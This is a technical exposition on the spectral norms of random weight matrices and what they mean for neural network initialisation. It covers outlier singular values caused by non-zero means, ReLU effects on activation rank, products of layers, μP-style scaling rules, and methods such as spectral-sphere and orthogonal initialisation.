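If the mean varies between entries, its effect depends on the singular values of the matrix of means, M. Suppose we add μ to the entries in the left half of A and subtract μ from those in the right half. M still has rank one and a singular value of |μ|√(mn), so the norm of A is about the same as with a constant mean. For Gaussian noise, its distribution is exactly the same, because flipping the signs of half the columns changes neither the distribution of the noise nor any singular value. The top right singular vector now partly aligns with a vector of +1s and −1s, and the entries of A average to about zero, so their average doesn't reveal the outlying singular value.

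Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that if M has a fixed number of non-zero singular values, each one above the threshold σ(mn)^(1/4) produces its own outlier at the position given by the rank-one formula.

*Singular Values of Large Non-Central Random Matrices* (Bryc and Silverstein, 2018) extends the 1994 expansion to such means. The result requires M to have a fixed rank K and distinct non-zero singular values that grow in proportion to √(mn), as they do when the pattern of means stays fixed. Each of the K largest singular values of W is then the corresponding singular value of M plus a fixed shift, a random term with mean zero, and an error that tends to zero in probability. The noise entries must be independent with mean zero and uniformly bounded fourth moments, but their distributions and variances can differ.

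In the simplest case, column j has its own mean μ_j and all entries have variance σ². The norm is then approximately normal with standard deviation σ, as before. The formula for its centre uses the root-mean-square of the column means instead of |μ|, both in θ and in the shift, so column means of opposite sign do not cancel.

Their rank-two example is a 40×100 matrix divided into four 20×50 blocks. The entries are uniform between −1 and 1 in the top-left block and uniform between 0 and 2 in the other three. Every entry has variance 1/3, and the block means are 0, 1, 1 and 1.

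| | Largest | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value of the matrix of means | 51.17 | 19.54 |
| Shift | 0.46 | 1.19 |
| Predicted singular value of W | 51.62 | 20.74 |
| Standard deviation | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The weaker component has the larger shift, because the shift is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value. Both components are well above the threshold of 4.6 and the bulk edge of 9.4. The exact formula gives 51.62 and 20.73, so the two methods agree closely even for this small matrix. Bryc and Silverstein also simulated 10,000 matrices at each of two sizes and compared the histograms with the normal prediction. They warn of an additional error for small matrices that their theorem does not control.

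The theorem was developed for population genetics, where each row of the data matrix is a person and each column is a genetic marker. People from the same subpopulation share the same expected values. With K subpopulations, the matrix of means has rank K.

Shmalo shows that the limits for the outliers still hold when the rank of M grows with the matrix, provided that the rank becomes a vanishing fraction of the dimension and the singular values of M stay bounded on the scale of the noise. When several components of M have equal or nearly equal strengths, one can predict the number and position of the outliers and the subspace that their singular vectors span, but not the individual singular vectors.

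### Noise that is not Gaussian

Most of the derivation above applies to any noise matrix. The equations for a and b come from algebra alone, and the distribution of the singular values and the position of the bulk edge follow from the Marchenko–Pastur law and the Bai–Yin theorem. We use the Gaussian assumption when we replace the weighted average of z/(z² − s²) with the unweighted average. Rotating a Gaussian matrix on either side does not change its distribution, so every fixed direction, including the all-ones direction, behaves like a random one.

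Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi state their theorem for almost any kind of noise, but with random directions u and v. They note that the directions can be fixed if the noise has this rotational symmetry. Uniform and ±σ weights do not have it, so the theorem does not cover adding a constant mean to them.

The direction can matter. For example, suppose we centre each row of A by subtracting its average, and then add μ = σ/10 to every entry. The centred noise maps v exactly to zero, so v is no longer a typical direction. The bulk is unchanged to leading order, but repeating the derivation gives a norm of θ²/√(θ² − 1), or 3.37 instead of 3.51, and the threshold rises from θ = 1 to θ = √2. The usual formula fails because centring makes the entries within each row dependent.

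Ding proves the same formulas for the outlier and the overlaps when the directions are fixed and the noise entries are independent and identically distributed with all moments finite. The proof uses an isotropic local law, a theorem that bounds the difference between the weighted average in any fixed direction and the plain average. The result covers uniform, truncated Gaussian and ±σ initialisers.

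When the rank of M grows, the weighted averages must be accurate for every direction in a subspace at once. Shmalo covers the subspace's unit sphere with a net, much as in the covering bound for the zero-mean norm. With more directions in the net, the probability of a large error in each must be smaller. The rank can be any vanishing fraction of the dimension if the entries satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality. This condition gives Gaussian-type concentration and holds for Gaussian and uniform entries. The isotropic local law alone, which also covers entries of ±σ, is enough for a rank proportional to log n.

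The fluctuations depend more on the distribution of the noise, though not by much when the mean is constant. Bao and colleagues show that the limiting distribution of the overlap generally involves the third and fourth moments of the entries. If the mean were concentrated in a single entry, the noise in that entry would visibly affect the result. The all-ones directions spread the mean evenly over all entries, so the only remaining difference from Gaussian noise is a shift proportional to the skewness. For A with μ = σ/10 and a skewness of 1, this shift lowers the squared overlap by about 0.0015, a third of its standard deviation. The usual initialisers are symmetric, so their skewness and the shift are both zero.

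### The sample mean of a zero-mean matrix

The average entry of a matrix drawn with μ = 0 is never exactly zero, but this accidental mean does not create an outlier in a large matrix. Its typical size is σ/√(mn), which gives a mean strength of only σ, whatever the size of the matrix. The threshold for an outlier is σ(mn)^(1/4), which grows with the matrix.

For A, the accidental mean strength is about 0.03 and the threshold is 1. To reach the threshold, the average of the entries would have to be 32 of its own standard deviations from zero, which has a probability below 10^(−220). For a 16,384×16,384 matrix, it would have to be 128 standard deviations from zero.

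For the same reason, subtracting the average entry from a freshly drawn zero-mean matrix barely changes its spectral norm. By the triangle inequality, the norm of A changes by at most about 0.03. The actual change is approximately the accidental mean strength multiplied by the two overlaps, each of typical size 1/√n. This gives about 0.00003, compared with a standard deviation of 0.008 for the norm.

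## What the norms say about signals passing through a layer

A has a spectral norm of 2, but it leaves the length of almost every input nearly unchanged. It lengthens fewer than one random input in 100,000 by more than 10%. We need both norms to predict what a layer does to a signal, because the Frobenius norm gives the gain of a typical input and the spectral norm gives the largest gain for any input.

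### Typical gain and largest gain

Suppose we fix an input x and then draw W = σG. Each output is a Gaussian number with variance σ²‖x‖², and the m outputs are independent, so ‖Wx‖²/(σ²‖x‖²) has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. The layer therefore multiplies the length of x by about

σ√m ≈ ‖W‖_F/√n,

with a relative standard deviation of about 1/√(2m). The expression on the right also works for matrices that are not random. For any W, the mean squared gain over uniformly random directions is exactly ‖W‖_F²/n.

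The largest gain is σ(√m + √n), which is 1 + √(n/m) times the typical gain. This factor also equals √(n/r), where r is the stable rank. The table adds a fourth matrix to the running examples, the output layer of a classifier with 4096 inputs and ten classes. LeCun's rule sets its σ to 1/64.

| | A | B | C | Output layer, 10×4096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gain in length | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.049 |
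| Largest gain in length | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Typical gain in RMS size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest gain in RMS size | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 21 |
| Relative spread of the typical gain | 2.2% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 22% |

Yang and colleagues claim that the two gains are of the same order whenever fan-out is at least fan-in. For Gaussian weights, this follows from the factor 1 + √(n/m), which is at most 2 when m ≥ n. For semi-orthogonal weights, whose singular values all equal 1, the two gains are equal when m ≥ n. The condition is stricter than necessary, because matrix C violates it and yet the ratio of its gains is 3 at any width, as long as n/m stays fixed.

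The output layer is different because the number of classes stays at ten while the width grows. Its ratio is 21 at a width of 4096 and 41 at 16,384. The ten rows span a ten-dimensional subspace of the inputs, and the layer sends everything outside that subspace to zero. At a width of 4096, a typical input has 10/4096 of its squared length in the subspace. All gains within the subspace lie between about 0.95 and 1.05, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the discarded directions. With semi-orthogonal weights, the ratio would still be √(4096/10), or about 20. Yang and colleagues therefore assume their condition for every layer except the last.

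The typical gain applies only while the weights are independent of the input, and training ends that independence at the first step. For a single example with layer input h, gradient descent changes the weights by

ΔW = −η·g·hᵀ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. This update has rank one and stretches h more than any other direction, so it acts on h with its full spectral norm. In the output layer above, an update with a spectral norm of 0.049, less than 5% of the layer's own, changes the outputs for that example by as much as their entire initial size. In B, the update would need two-thirds of the layer's spectral norm to do the same.

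### ReLU inputs and a weight mean

Weights with a non-zero mean treat one direction differently from the rest, and the outputs of a ReLU lean towards exactly that direction. If the numbers entering the ReLU are standard normal, those leaving it have mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and mean square 1/2. The share of the squared length of the activation vector x that lies along the all-ones direction is then

(1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 32%.

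For an unrelated direction the share would be about 1/n, or 0.1% at a width of 1024.

When μ = 0 this makes no difference, since a Gaussian matrix has the same typical gain in every direction. For A with μ = σ/10, all outputs share a shift of μ(x₁ + … + x_n) = 3.2 × 0.40 = 1.28. The random part of the weights spreads the outputs around this shift with a standard deviation of 0.71. Under these assumptions, the ratio of the shift to the standard deviation is (μ/σ)·√(n/π).

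The gain for such an input is √(σ²m + θ²/π). The next table compares this gain with the limiting spectral norm. It also gives the fraction of outputs that are positive and would therefore stay active after a ReLU.

| μ in A | Shared shift | Units active | Gain for a ReLU input | Limiting ‖W‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 2 |
| σ/100 | 0.13 | 57% | 1.02 | 2 |
| σ/32 | 0.40 | 71% | 1.15 | 2 |
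| σ/10 | 1.28 | 96% | 2.06 | 3.51 |
| −σ/10 | −1.28 | 4% | 2.06 | 3.51 |

In the second and third rows, the mean is at or below the outlier threshold, so it doesn't affect the spectral norm to leading order, but it already changes how many units fire. The Frobenius norm doesn't reveal the problem either. At μ = σ/10, the typical gain computed from the Frobenius norm is 1.005, which is correct for a random direction but half the true gain for a ReLU input.

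The sign of the mean can't be read from either norm, but it determines whether most units are active at the next ReLU. With μ = σ/10, nearly every unit is active, so the ReLU acts almost like the identity. With μ = −σ/10, only about 36 of the 1024 units are active, and the RMS size of the activations drops from 0.71 to 0.07.

The shift also makes the layer's outputs for different inputs more similar, because it barely depends on the input, varying by about 0.06 between unrelated inputs of the same size. The ReLU activations for two such inputs have a cosine similarity of 1/π, or 0.32. A zero-mean Gaussian layer roughly preserves that value, but A with μ = σ/10 raises it to 0.84.

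Layer normalisation subtracts the average over the units from each unit's value, so it removes the shared shift if it comes directly after the matrix multiplication. Batch normalisation instead subtracts each unit's average over a batch of examples, which is not enough to remove the shift. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (2020) compares PyTorch's usual uniform weights, between −1/√n and 1/√n, with weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 2/√n. Both have the same variance, but the second set has a mean of √3 standard deviations instead of zero. With the shifted weights, fully connected networks with batch normalisation learned much more slowly, and their activations lost much of their rank. Two standard image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, could no longer fit the training images of CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small pictures.

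A short calculation suggests why batch normalisation fails here. Subtracting a unit's average over the batch removes the constant part of the shift, but the sum x₁ + … + x_n still varies from example to example, and every unit receives that variation. Suppose the inputs to a layer are uncorrelated across the batch and each has variance s². The random part of the weights gives each output a variance of s²/3, and the shared part adds s², so three-quarters of the variation is common to all units after one layer. The inputs to the next layer therefore rise and fall together, which makes their sum vary far more, and the shared part of the weights then accounts for almost all of the variation in the outputs.

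### The stable rank of activations

The share of 1/π also limits the stable rank of the activations, even when the weights have mean zero. The activation vectors for a batch of inputs form a matrix H, with one row per unit and one column per input. If every column has 1/π of its squared length along the same direction, then multiplying H on the left by the unit vector in that direction gives a row whose squared length is ‖H‖_F²/π. The squared spectral norm of H is at least this large, so the stable rank of H is at most π, whatever the layer width or batch size. The weight matrix A, by comparison, has a stable rank of 256.

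Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, prove two versions of this bound for ReLU layers, each with high probability and a small margin above π. In one, the weights are fixed and the inputs are Gaussian. In the other, the inputs and all earlier layers are fixed and only the layer's own weights are Gaussian, so the bound applies at any depth at initialisation. (One formula in the paper gives the mean of a ReLU output as 1/(2π) instead of 1/√(2π), but the bound of π is consistent with the correct value.)

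The result extends to transformers with ReLU activations. The activations inside each block's two-layer network, which are the inputs to a matrix like C, have a stable rank of at most 2π. For the normalised signals that enter the other matrices, the bound grows with the square of the depth but not with the width or the length of the text.

Activations with a stable rank of 3 can still occupy many more than three directions. About 68% of their squared length lies outside the mean direction. For Gaussian inputs and weights, with as many units as inputs up to a constant factor and enough examples, Davis and Drusvyatskiy show that this remainder is well spread out. After the mean is subtracted, every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix lies between two positive constants. The activation matrix is therefore like the diagonal matrix with a single 10 and a hundred 1s, where one large singular value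 keeps the stable rank low despite the many ordinary ones.

In a training run of a small GPT-style language model, they found that the stable rank of these inner activations stayed far below its maximum of 3072 throughout training. The one-hot matrix that feeds the embedding layer had a higher stable rank, about 26. Each column of this matrix has a single 1 marking which token (word or word fragment) occurs at that position, so the matrix's stable rank is exactly one divided by the frequency of the most common token, which made up about 1/26 of the text.

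The spectral norm of the weights is also a poor guide to the signal when inputs are one-hot. A Gaussian embedding matrix with 1024 rows and one column for each of the model's 50,257 tokens has a spectral norm of about 256σ, but each input selects just one column. A typical column has length 32σ and the longest about 35σ, so no token has a gain near 256σ.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy studied when optimisers such as Muon, which equalise the singular values of an update, beat ordinary gradient descent. By their analysis, the equalised update should do better when the squared ratio of the gradient's nuclear norm to its Frobenius norm exceeds the stable rank of the incoming activations. For the embedding layer, that squared ratio grew from about 100 to 400 during training, while the stable rank was 26. This margin is much smaller than in the inner layers, and switching the embedding to Muon changed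 the loss curves only slightly.

The low stable rank depends on the activation function having a non-zero mean. SwiGLU, a gated activation, multiplies a smooth function similar to the ReLU by a second, independent linear function of the input. At Gaussian initialisation, the second factor is equally likely to be negative or positive, so the products have a mean close to zero and the stable rank grows in proportion to the width. In an experiment with random SwiGLU features, gradient descent beat the equalised update, as the criterion predicted.

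### An outlier in the features

A component of the weights along the all-ones direction can create a second large singular value in the activations. Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026) study this in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* using the conjugate kernel, which is HᵀH divided by the number of units. Each entry of the kernel measures how similar the activations are for a pair of inputs.

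Each weight is a standard normal draw plus a constant shared by all the incoming weights of the same unit. The constants are random with mean zero, and their size is proportional to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of units. With a proportionality factor of 1 and 10,000 units, a typical constant is a tenth of the normal draw's standard deviation. The numbers of inputs, units and examples all grow in proportion to one another.

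A first-order expansion gives the constant's effect on the kernel. Let a_i be the constant for unit i and s_j the sum of the entries of input j. The constant adds a_i·s_j to what the unit receives, which changes the unit's activation by about b·a_i·s_j, where b is the average slope of the activation function. These changes form a rank-one matrix. Its contribution to the kernel has an eigenvalue proportional to √N, while the bulk of the kernel's eigenvalues stays bounded and keeps its usual shape. Cranston and colleagues prove that the kernel's largest eigenvalue grows this way when b is not zero, and that its eigenvector aligns completely with the vector of sums s_j, so the layer's dominant feature is the sum of each input's entries.

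Their setting differs from a constant μ because the constants average to zero across units, so there is no shared shift, and because the theorem requires an activation function centred to have mean zero. The outlier therefore comes entirely from the input side of the added component.

Such a component can be useful if the sum of the inputs matters for the task. The data in this study form four clusters, with two opposite clusters in each class, so no linear boundary separates the classes. The two clusters of one class lie on opposite sides of the origin along the all-ones direction. The sum s_j has opposite signs for these two clusters, so it cannot identify the class, but its square can. If the activation function has enough curvature, smaller outliers appear that contain these squares and partly align with the class labels.

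### Many layers

The spectral norm of a product of linear layers is at most the product of their spectral norms, so ten independent square layers like A can lengthen an input by a factor of at most 2¹⁰ = 1024. An input would reach this bound only if each layer's longest output pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In independent Gaussian matrices these directions are unrelated, so the input that the first layer stretches most grows by a factor of 2 there and only about 1 in each later layer. Some other inputs grow somewhat more overall because several layers stretch them moderately.

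Nait Saada and Naderi (2024), in *A simple proof of almost sure convergence for the largest singular value*, give the exact limit. For L independent n×n Gaussian matrices with entries of variance 1/n,

‖W₁W₂…W_L‖ → √((L+1)^(L+1)/L^L) almost surely as n grows.

The entries are distributed as N(0, n^(−1/2)), where the second number is the standard deviation. For L = 1 the limit is 2, and for large L it is close to √(e(L + ½)), where e ≈ 2.718.

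| Layers L | Product of the norms | Norm of the product | Stable rank of the product at width 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 256 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.60 | 152 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.86 | 69 |
| 10 | 1024 | 5.34 | 36 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 7.46 | 18 |

The typical gain stays at 1 for any number of layers. At ten layers, the product of the layers' spectral norms overestimates the largest gain by a factor of 190. *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) notes that the average growth per layer, which is the Lth root of the limiting norm for L layers, tends to 1 as L increases, so the largest gain does not grow exponentially with depth.

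The proof extends the moment method that Geman used for a single matrix. Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, had already derived the limiting distribution of the squared singular values of the product. The average of their kth powers tends to the Fuss–Catalan number

(Lk + k)! / (k!·(Lk + 1)!),

which for L = 1 is the Catalan number from the single-matrix case. These numbers grow roughly like the kth power of (L+1)^(L+1)/L^L, which gives the edge of the distribution. To rule out a singular value beyond the edge, Nait Saada and Naderi start from an exact formula for the moments at finite n, and let k grow in proportion to log n.

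The stable ranks in the table follow from the expected squared Frobenius norm of the product, which is n at every depth. They fall roughly as n/(e(L + ½)). This formula assumes that the depth is small compared with the width, and it must fail before L reaches about n/e, where it would give a stable rank below 1. If the width stays fixed and the depth keeps growing, the product divided by its norm approaches a matrix of rank one. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* proves that this happens for Gaussian weights even with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. With batch normalisation, the number of significant directions stays at least of order √n on average over the layers, provided that the weight branch beside each skip connection is sufficiently small and some further technical assumptions hold.

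If ten layers share their weights, the relevant norm is that of A¹⁰. In *Limiting Behavior of the Norm of Products of Random Matrices*, Bai and Yin (1986) proved a bound of (k + 1)σ^k on the norm of the kth power of W/√n. For A¹⁰ this bound is 11, about twice the limit of 5.34 for ten independent matrices. It is probably not sharp for k above 1. According to *Generating random density matrices* (2010), the singular values of a power of one Gaussian matrix follow the same limiting distribution as those of a product of independent ones, so the norm of A¹⁰ should lie between about 5.34 and 11.

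*On Words of non-Hermitian Random Matrices* (2019) proves that, for complex Gaussian matrices, any product of L factors has this limiting distribution, even if matrices repeat, provided that no factor is a conjugate transpose. Transposes make a difference because Aᵀ stretches vectors most in the direction of A's longest output for a unit input. The norm of AᵀA is therefore 4, the product of the two factors' norms, compared with 2.60 for the product of two independent matrices.

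Bai and Yin applied their bound to a layer that feeds its output back into itself, described by x = 1 + Wx/√n, where 1 is the vector of ones and σ is below 1. When σ = 0.9 and n is large, the spectral norm of W/√n is about 1.8, so the norm alone is not enough to prove that a signal shrinks to zero over repeated passes. But their bound for 34 passes, 35 × 0.9³⁴, is below 1, so for large n every vector is shorter after 34 passes. For weights with a finite fourth moment, Bai and Yin prove that any fixed number of entries of x behave in the limit like independent normal variables with mean 1 and variance σ²/(1 − σ²), which is about 4.3 here. This variance is the sum σ² + σ⁴ + σ⁶ + …, whose terms are the squared typical gains after one pass, two passes, three passes and so on.

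When the weights have a nonzero mean, multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives a much closer estimate of how much the network can lengthen a signal. This is because the constant part of every square layer acts only on the all-ones component of its input, and its output lies in the same direction. For ten independent linear layers like A, each with μ = σ/10, the product lengthens the all-ones input by a factor of at least about 3.2¹⁰, or 113,000. Multiplying the ten spectral norms of 3.51 gives 286,000, which is too large by a factor of at most 2.5, compared with 190 without the mean. With ReLUs between the layers the growth is similar, because a positive mean soon keeps almost every unit active. The activations grow about 3.2-fold per layer, and the share of their squared length along the all-ones direction rises from 32% to 78% after one layer and settles near 90%.

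## Choosing the initial scale

A Gaussian layer's largest gain is always above its typical gain, so no choice of σ can set both to 1. LeCun's and He's rules fix the typical gain: they set σ² to 1/n or 2/n so that an ordinary signal keeps its size. The alternative is to fix the largest gain, by giving the matrix a spectral norm of √(m/n) and therefore an RMS-to-RMS norm of 1. Setting σ(√m + √n) equal to √(m/n) gives

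σ = √(m/n) / (√m + √n).

LeCun's σ is larger than this by a factor of 1 + √(n/m).

| | A | B | C | Output layer, 10×4096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target norm √(m/n) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.049 |
| σ for the target norm | 0.0156 | 0.0208 | 0.0052 | 0.00074 |
| σ under LeCun's rule | 0.0313 | 0.0313 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| LeCun's σ relative to the target σ | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 21 |
| Typical gain in RMS size at the target norm | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.047 |

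The second rule weakens the typical signal. Ten square linear layers with a norm of 1 would shrink an ordinary input about a thousandfold. In practice, normalisation layers, skip connections or a constant in front of √(m/n) make up for this. The rule is meant to set how the norm changes with a layer's shape, and it leaves the constant to tuning. For A, B and C, the two rules differ only by a constant factor, which stays the same if all widths grow together. For the output layer, the gap grows with the width of the network, so no constant factor can close it.

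### The spectral scaling condition

The target √(m/n) comes from Yang and colleagues. They want the entries of every hidden layer's activations to be of order one, and to change by an amount of order one at each training step, however wide the network is. Their spectral scaling condition achieves this by requiring the weights W and each update ΔW to have spectral norms proportional to √(m/n), with constants that do not depend on width.

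An input with n entries of order one has length about √n, so the output has length at most √(m/n)·√n = √m, which is the length of m entries of order one. The argument must also show that signals come close to this limit. Signals passing through the initial weights come close when m ≥ n, and an update computed from a single example always brings that example's input close to the limit. For larger batches, Yang and colleagues rely on measurements. In networks with 300 units per layer, the stable rank of an update stayed below 10 even for large batches of images.

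This difference in rank explains why weights and updates with the same spectral norm can have very different entries. A has a spectral norm of 2 and entries of about 1/32. A rank-one update with the same norm, spread evenly over the matrix, has entries of 2/1024 = 1/512, which is 16 times smaller. This ratio is the square root of A's stable rank, so it grows like √n and reaches 32 at a width of 4096. The individual weights of a very wide network barely move during training, but the same updates can change the spectral norm and the layer's outputs substantially.

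To turn the condition into settings, Yang and colleagues simplify the formula for σ to

σ ∝ (1/√n)·min(1, √(m/n)).

With a constant of 1, the resulting norm is between one and two times the target. The value of σ is then the same as LeCun's for A and B, and half of LeCun's for C. With a constant of √2, σ matches He's rule for every layer with at least as many outputs as inputs.

The learning rate for gradient descent follows from a similar estimate. A step should change the loss by order one, and for low-rank updates this change is roughly the norm of the update times the norm of the gradient. Since the update has norm of order √(m/n), the gradient's norm must be of order √(n/m), so the learning rate must be proportional to m/n.

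For a network with hidden width N and fixed numbers of inputs and outputs, these rules reproduce the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived in 2021 with a much longer argument. The output layer's σ falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N, and its learning rate also falls as 1/N. μP is useful because one can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. "Maximal" means that if any of the norms grew faster with width, training would diverge in wide networks.

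Yang and colleagues compared μP with the neural tangent parametrisation, an older scheme in which each layer's learning rate is proportional to 1/n. They trained three-layer ReLU networks with widths from 16 to 4096 to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 small images. Under μP, the relative change in the hidden features was about the same at every width, and so was the relative change in the middle weight matrix, measured in the spectral norm. Under the older scheme, both fell like 1/√N. The relative change in a weight matrix can shrink with width in the Frobenius norm even when it does not in the spectral norm, so the Frobenius norm is a misleading measure of how much a network has learned.

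The experiment gives little evidence about the initial scale of hidden layers, though, because both schemes started the first two layers with He's variance. They differed in their learning rates and in the output layer, where μP's σ was 64 times smaller at a width of 4096.

### Other optimisers and deeper networks

The spectral norm of the initial weights does not depend on the optimiser, so neither does the rule for σ. In *Extending μP*, Gupta, Ngom and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the initial scale of Yang and colleagues and work out a separate learning rate for each of six optimisers, including AdamW. AdamW's updates have entries of order one. If such an update has low rank, its spectral norm is about √(mn), and a learning rate proportional to 1/n reduces this to √(m/n). For Muon, whose updates already have a controlled spectral norm, the learning rate for hidden layers can stay constant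 as width increases. In tests on small language models, the best learning rate did not change with width. With the optimiser Sophia on a Llama 2 model, for example, it was 0.1 at every width. The theory assumes a fixed batch size, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation because larger models usually train best with larger batches.

Depth changes the requirement at initialisation. Zheng and colleagues consider networks with L residual blocks, each of which adds α·W₂W₁h to its input h, where α is a fixed multiplier. At initialisation the L contributions point in unrelated directions, so their squared sizes add, and contributions of size 1/√L would be small enough. Updates, however, push in a common direction, so their effects add directly and each block's share must be of order 1/L.

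Write a and b for the RMS-to-RMS norms of the two matrices, and Δa and Δb for those of their updates. The conditions on the updates are that α·a·Δb, α·Δa·b and α·Δa·Δb are all of order 1/L. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

α·a·b ∝ 1/L,

which is a stricter condition on the initial weights than stability at initialisation requires. With a single matrix per block there is no product Δa·Δb, and 1/√L is enough.

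In practice, the hidden matrices keep the σ they would have in a shallow network, and the multiplier α is scaled by 1/L, so going from 4 blocks to 256 makes α 64 times smaller. Zheng and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with widths up to 4096 and depths up to 256, on 300 million tokens per run. The best learning rate, relative to that of a small base model, hardly changed, whereas with the 1/√L rule it shifted as depth increased.

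With one version of Muon, standard settings also seemed to transfer well across the depths tested. Those runs became unstable only after Zheng and colleagues removed the normalisation layers, whereas the 1/L rule still worked at a depth of 256. With Sophia, standard settings reached a lower loss in one comparison when the learning rate was retuned for each size. The condition predicts whether settings transfer between sizes, but not which settings give the lowest loss.

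Yi (2026), in *MuCon*, compares three of these recipes: μP, an earlier width-and-depth scheme called CompleteP, and a version for Muon. All three use the same initial variances and multiply the network's final output by a factor proportional to 1/N. Yi warns that this factor matters most when the output layer shares its weights with the token embedding. In that case, each token vector's dot product with itself grows in proportion to N, so a factor that shrank more slowly than 1/N would let the outputs grow with width.

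### Holding the weights on a sphere

The norm of a weight matrix normally drifts during training, but Hyperball and related optimisers hold it fixed. According to *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026), they typically fix it at its initial value, so the initial scale lasts for the whole run.

Xie and colleagues fix the spectral norm at c√(m/n). They draw a Gaussian matrix, divide it by its measured spectral norm and multiply by the target, so the σ of the draw makes no difference. Each training step then moves along the sphere of matrices with that norm, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given spectral norm of the update. The constant c sets how much each block contributes relative to the signal passing through the skip connection. Of the values they tried, about 2 worked best. With c = 2, a square matrix has a norm of 2,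 the same as under LeCun's rule. B has a norm of 4 instead of LeCun's 3, and C has a norm of 1 instead of 1.5.

On a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the spectral sphere optimiser needed 19% fewer steps than AdamW to reach the same loss, and Muon needed 12% fewer. All three used a learning rate tuned for AdamW. Each spectral sphere step took 11% longer than a Muon step, so on these timings the spectral sphere saved about 8% of AdamW's training time and Muon about 10%. A simpler variant, MuonSphere, only rescales the weights before an ordinary Muon step. It took 1% longer per step than Muon and averaged 56.2 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the full method and 55.3 for Muon. Because the radius sets both the initial norm and the norm held throughout training, these results cannot separate the benefit of a good initial scale from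 that of holding it.

Xie and colleagues also found that it matters which weights are treated as a single matrix. Software often stores the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer as one block. At a width of 1024, this block has 3072 rows, and the target formula gives it a σ 27% larger than it gives each of the three square matrices. In their tests of how to divide up the weights, splitting this block down to individual attention heads produced the largest improvement. Splitting a similar block in the feed-forward layers barely changed the loss.

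### Three ways to set the norm

The formula for σ is accurate and trivial to compute. For the shape of A it gives σ = 1/64 and a norm of 0.996 ± 0.004. The usual mistake is to swap m and n, which is easy to do because some libraries store the inputs along the rows. Swapping them makes σ wrong by a factor of m/n, so it is four times too small for B, four times too large for C and 410 times too large for the output layer. Even Yang and colleagues print the conversion factor for the RMS-to-RMS norm upside down in their appendix, as √(m/n) instead of √(n/m).

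Embedding layers need a different target because √(m/n) is meant for inputs with n entries of order one, whereas a one-hot input has Euclidean length 1. Yang and colleagues replace √n by 1, so σ should be of order one. Without this change, the formula for σ gives 0.00056 for an embedding with 1024 outputs and 50,257 tokens, which is almost two thousand times too small.

Dividing by the measured norm, as Xie and colleagues do, works for any distribution of the entries and needs no formula. Computing the norm from a full singular value decomposition takes on the order of mn·min(m, n) operations, which is practical once at the start of training but usually too slow to repeat at every step. Power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ, is much faster. If it stops too early, it underestimates the norm, and the rescaled matrix is too large.

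A more serious mistake is to rescale A to a norm of 1 by dividing it by its current norm when that norm comes mostly from an unintended mean μ in the entries.

| μ in A | Measured norm | Norm of the random part after rescaling | Typical gain for inputs that sum to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| σ/10 | 3.51 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| σ | 32.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With μ = σ, we divide by 32 instead of 2, so the random part ends up 16 times too small. The matrix still passes any check of its spectral norm, but it nearly erases every component of the input except the sum of its entries. Rescaling also leaves μ/σ unchanged, so for a ReLU input the outputs still share a shift 18 times as large as the differences between them. Subtracting the average entry before measuring the norm prevents both problems, and barely changes a matrix whose entries were drawn with mean zero. Using the formula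 for σ would not have revealed the mean either, but it would have given the random part the right size.

The third method is orthogonal initialisation, which applies a QR decomposition to a Gaussian matrix to turn its columns (or rows, if there are fewer of them) into perpendicular vectors of length 1. All the singular values are then 1, so multiplying the matrix by √(m/n) gives the target norm exactly. For layers with at least as many outputs as inputs, every input then has an RMS gain of exactly 1, so there is no need to choose between typical and largest gain. For C, the largest gain is 1 and the typical gain is 0.5, compared with a typical gain of 0.33 for a Gaussian matrix of the same norm.

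The QR decomposition also takes a number of operations proportional to mn·min(m, n), which is a few billion for the shape of A. The typical mistake is to forget the factor √(m/n). Without it, a matrix with the shape of B has a norm of 1 and halves the RMS size of every input.

Lee, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Optimized Weight Initialization on the Stiefel Manifold for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that orthogonal weights are less beneficial in strongly non-linear networks, because the activation functions distort the signal between layers. *PC Layer* (2026) raises a different objection, to keeping weights orthogonal during training. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so a linear network built from them could never amplify one direction more than another. This objection does not apply to orthogonal initialisation alone, since training can then change the singular values.

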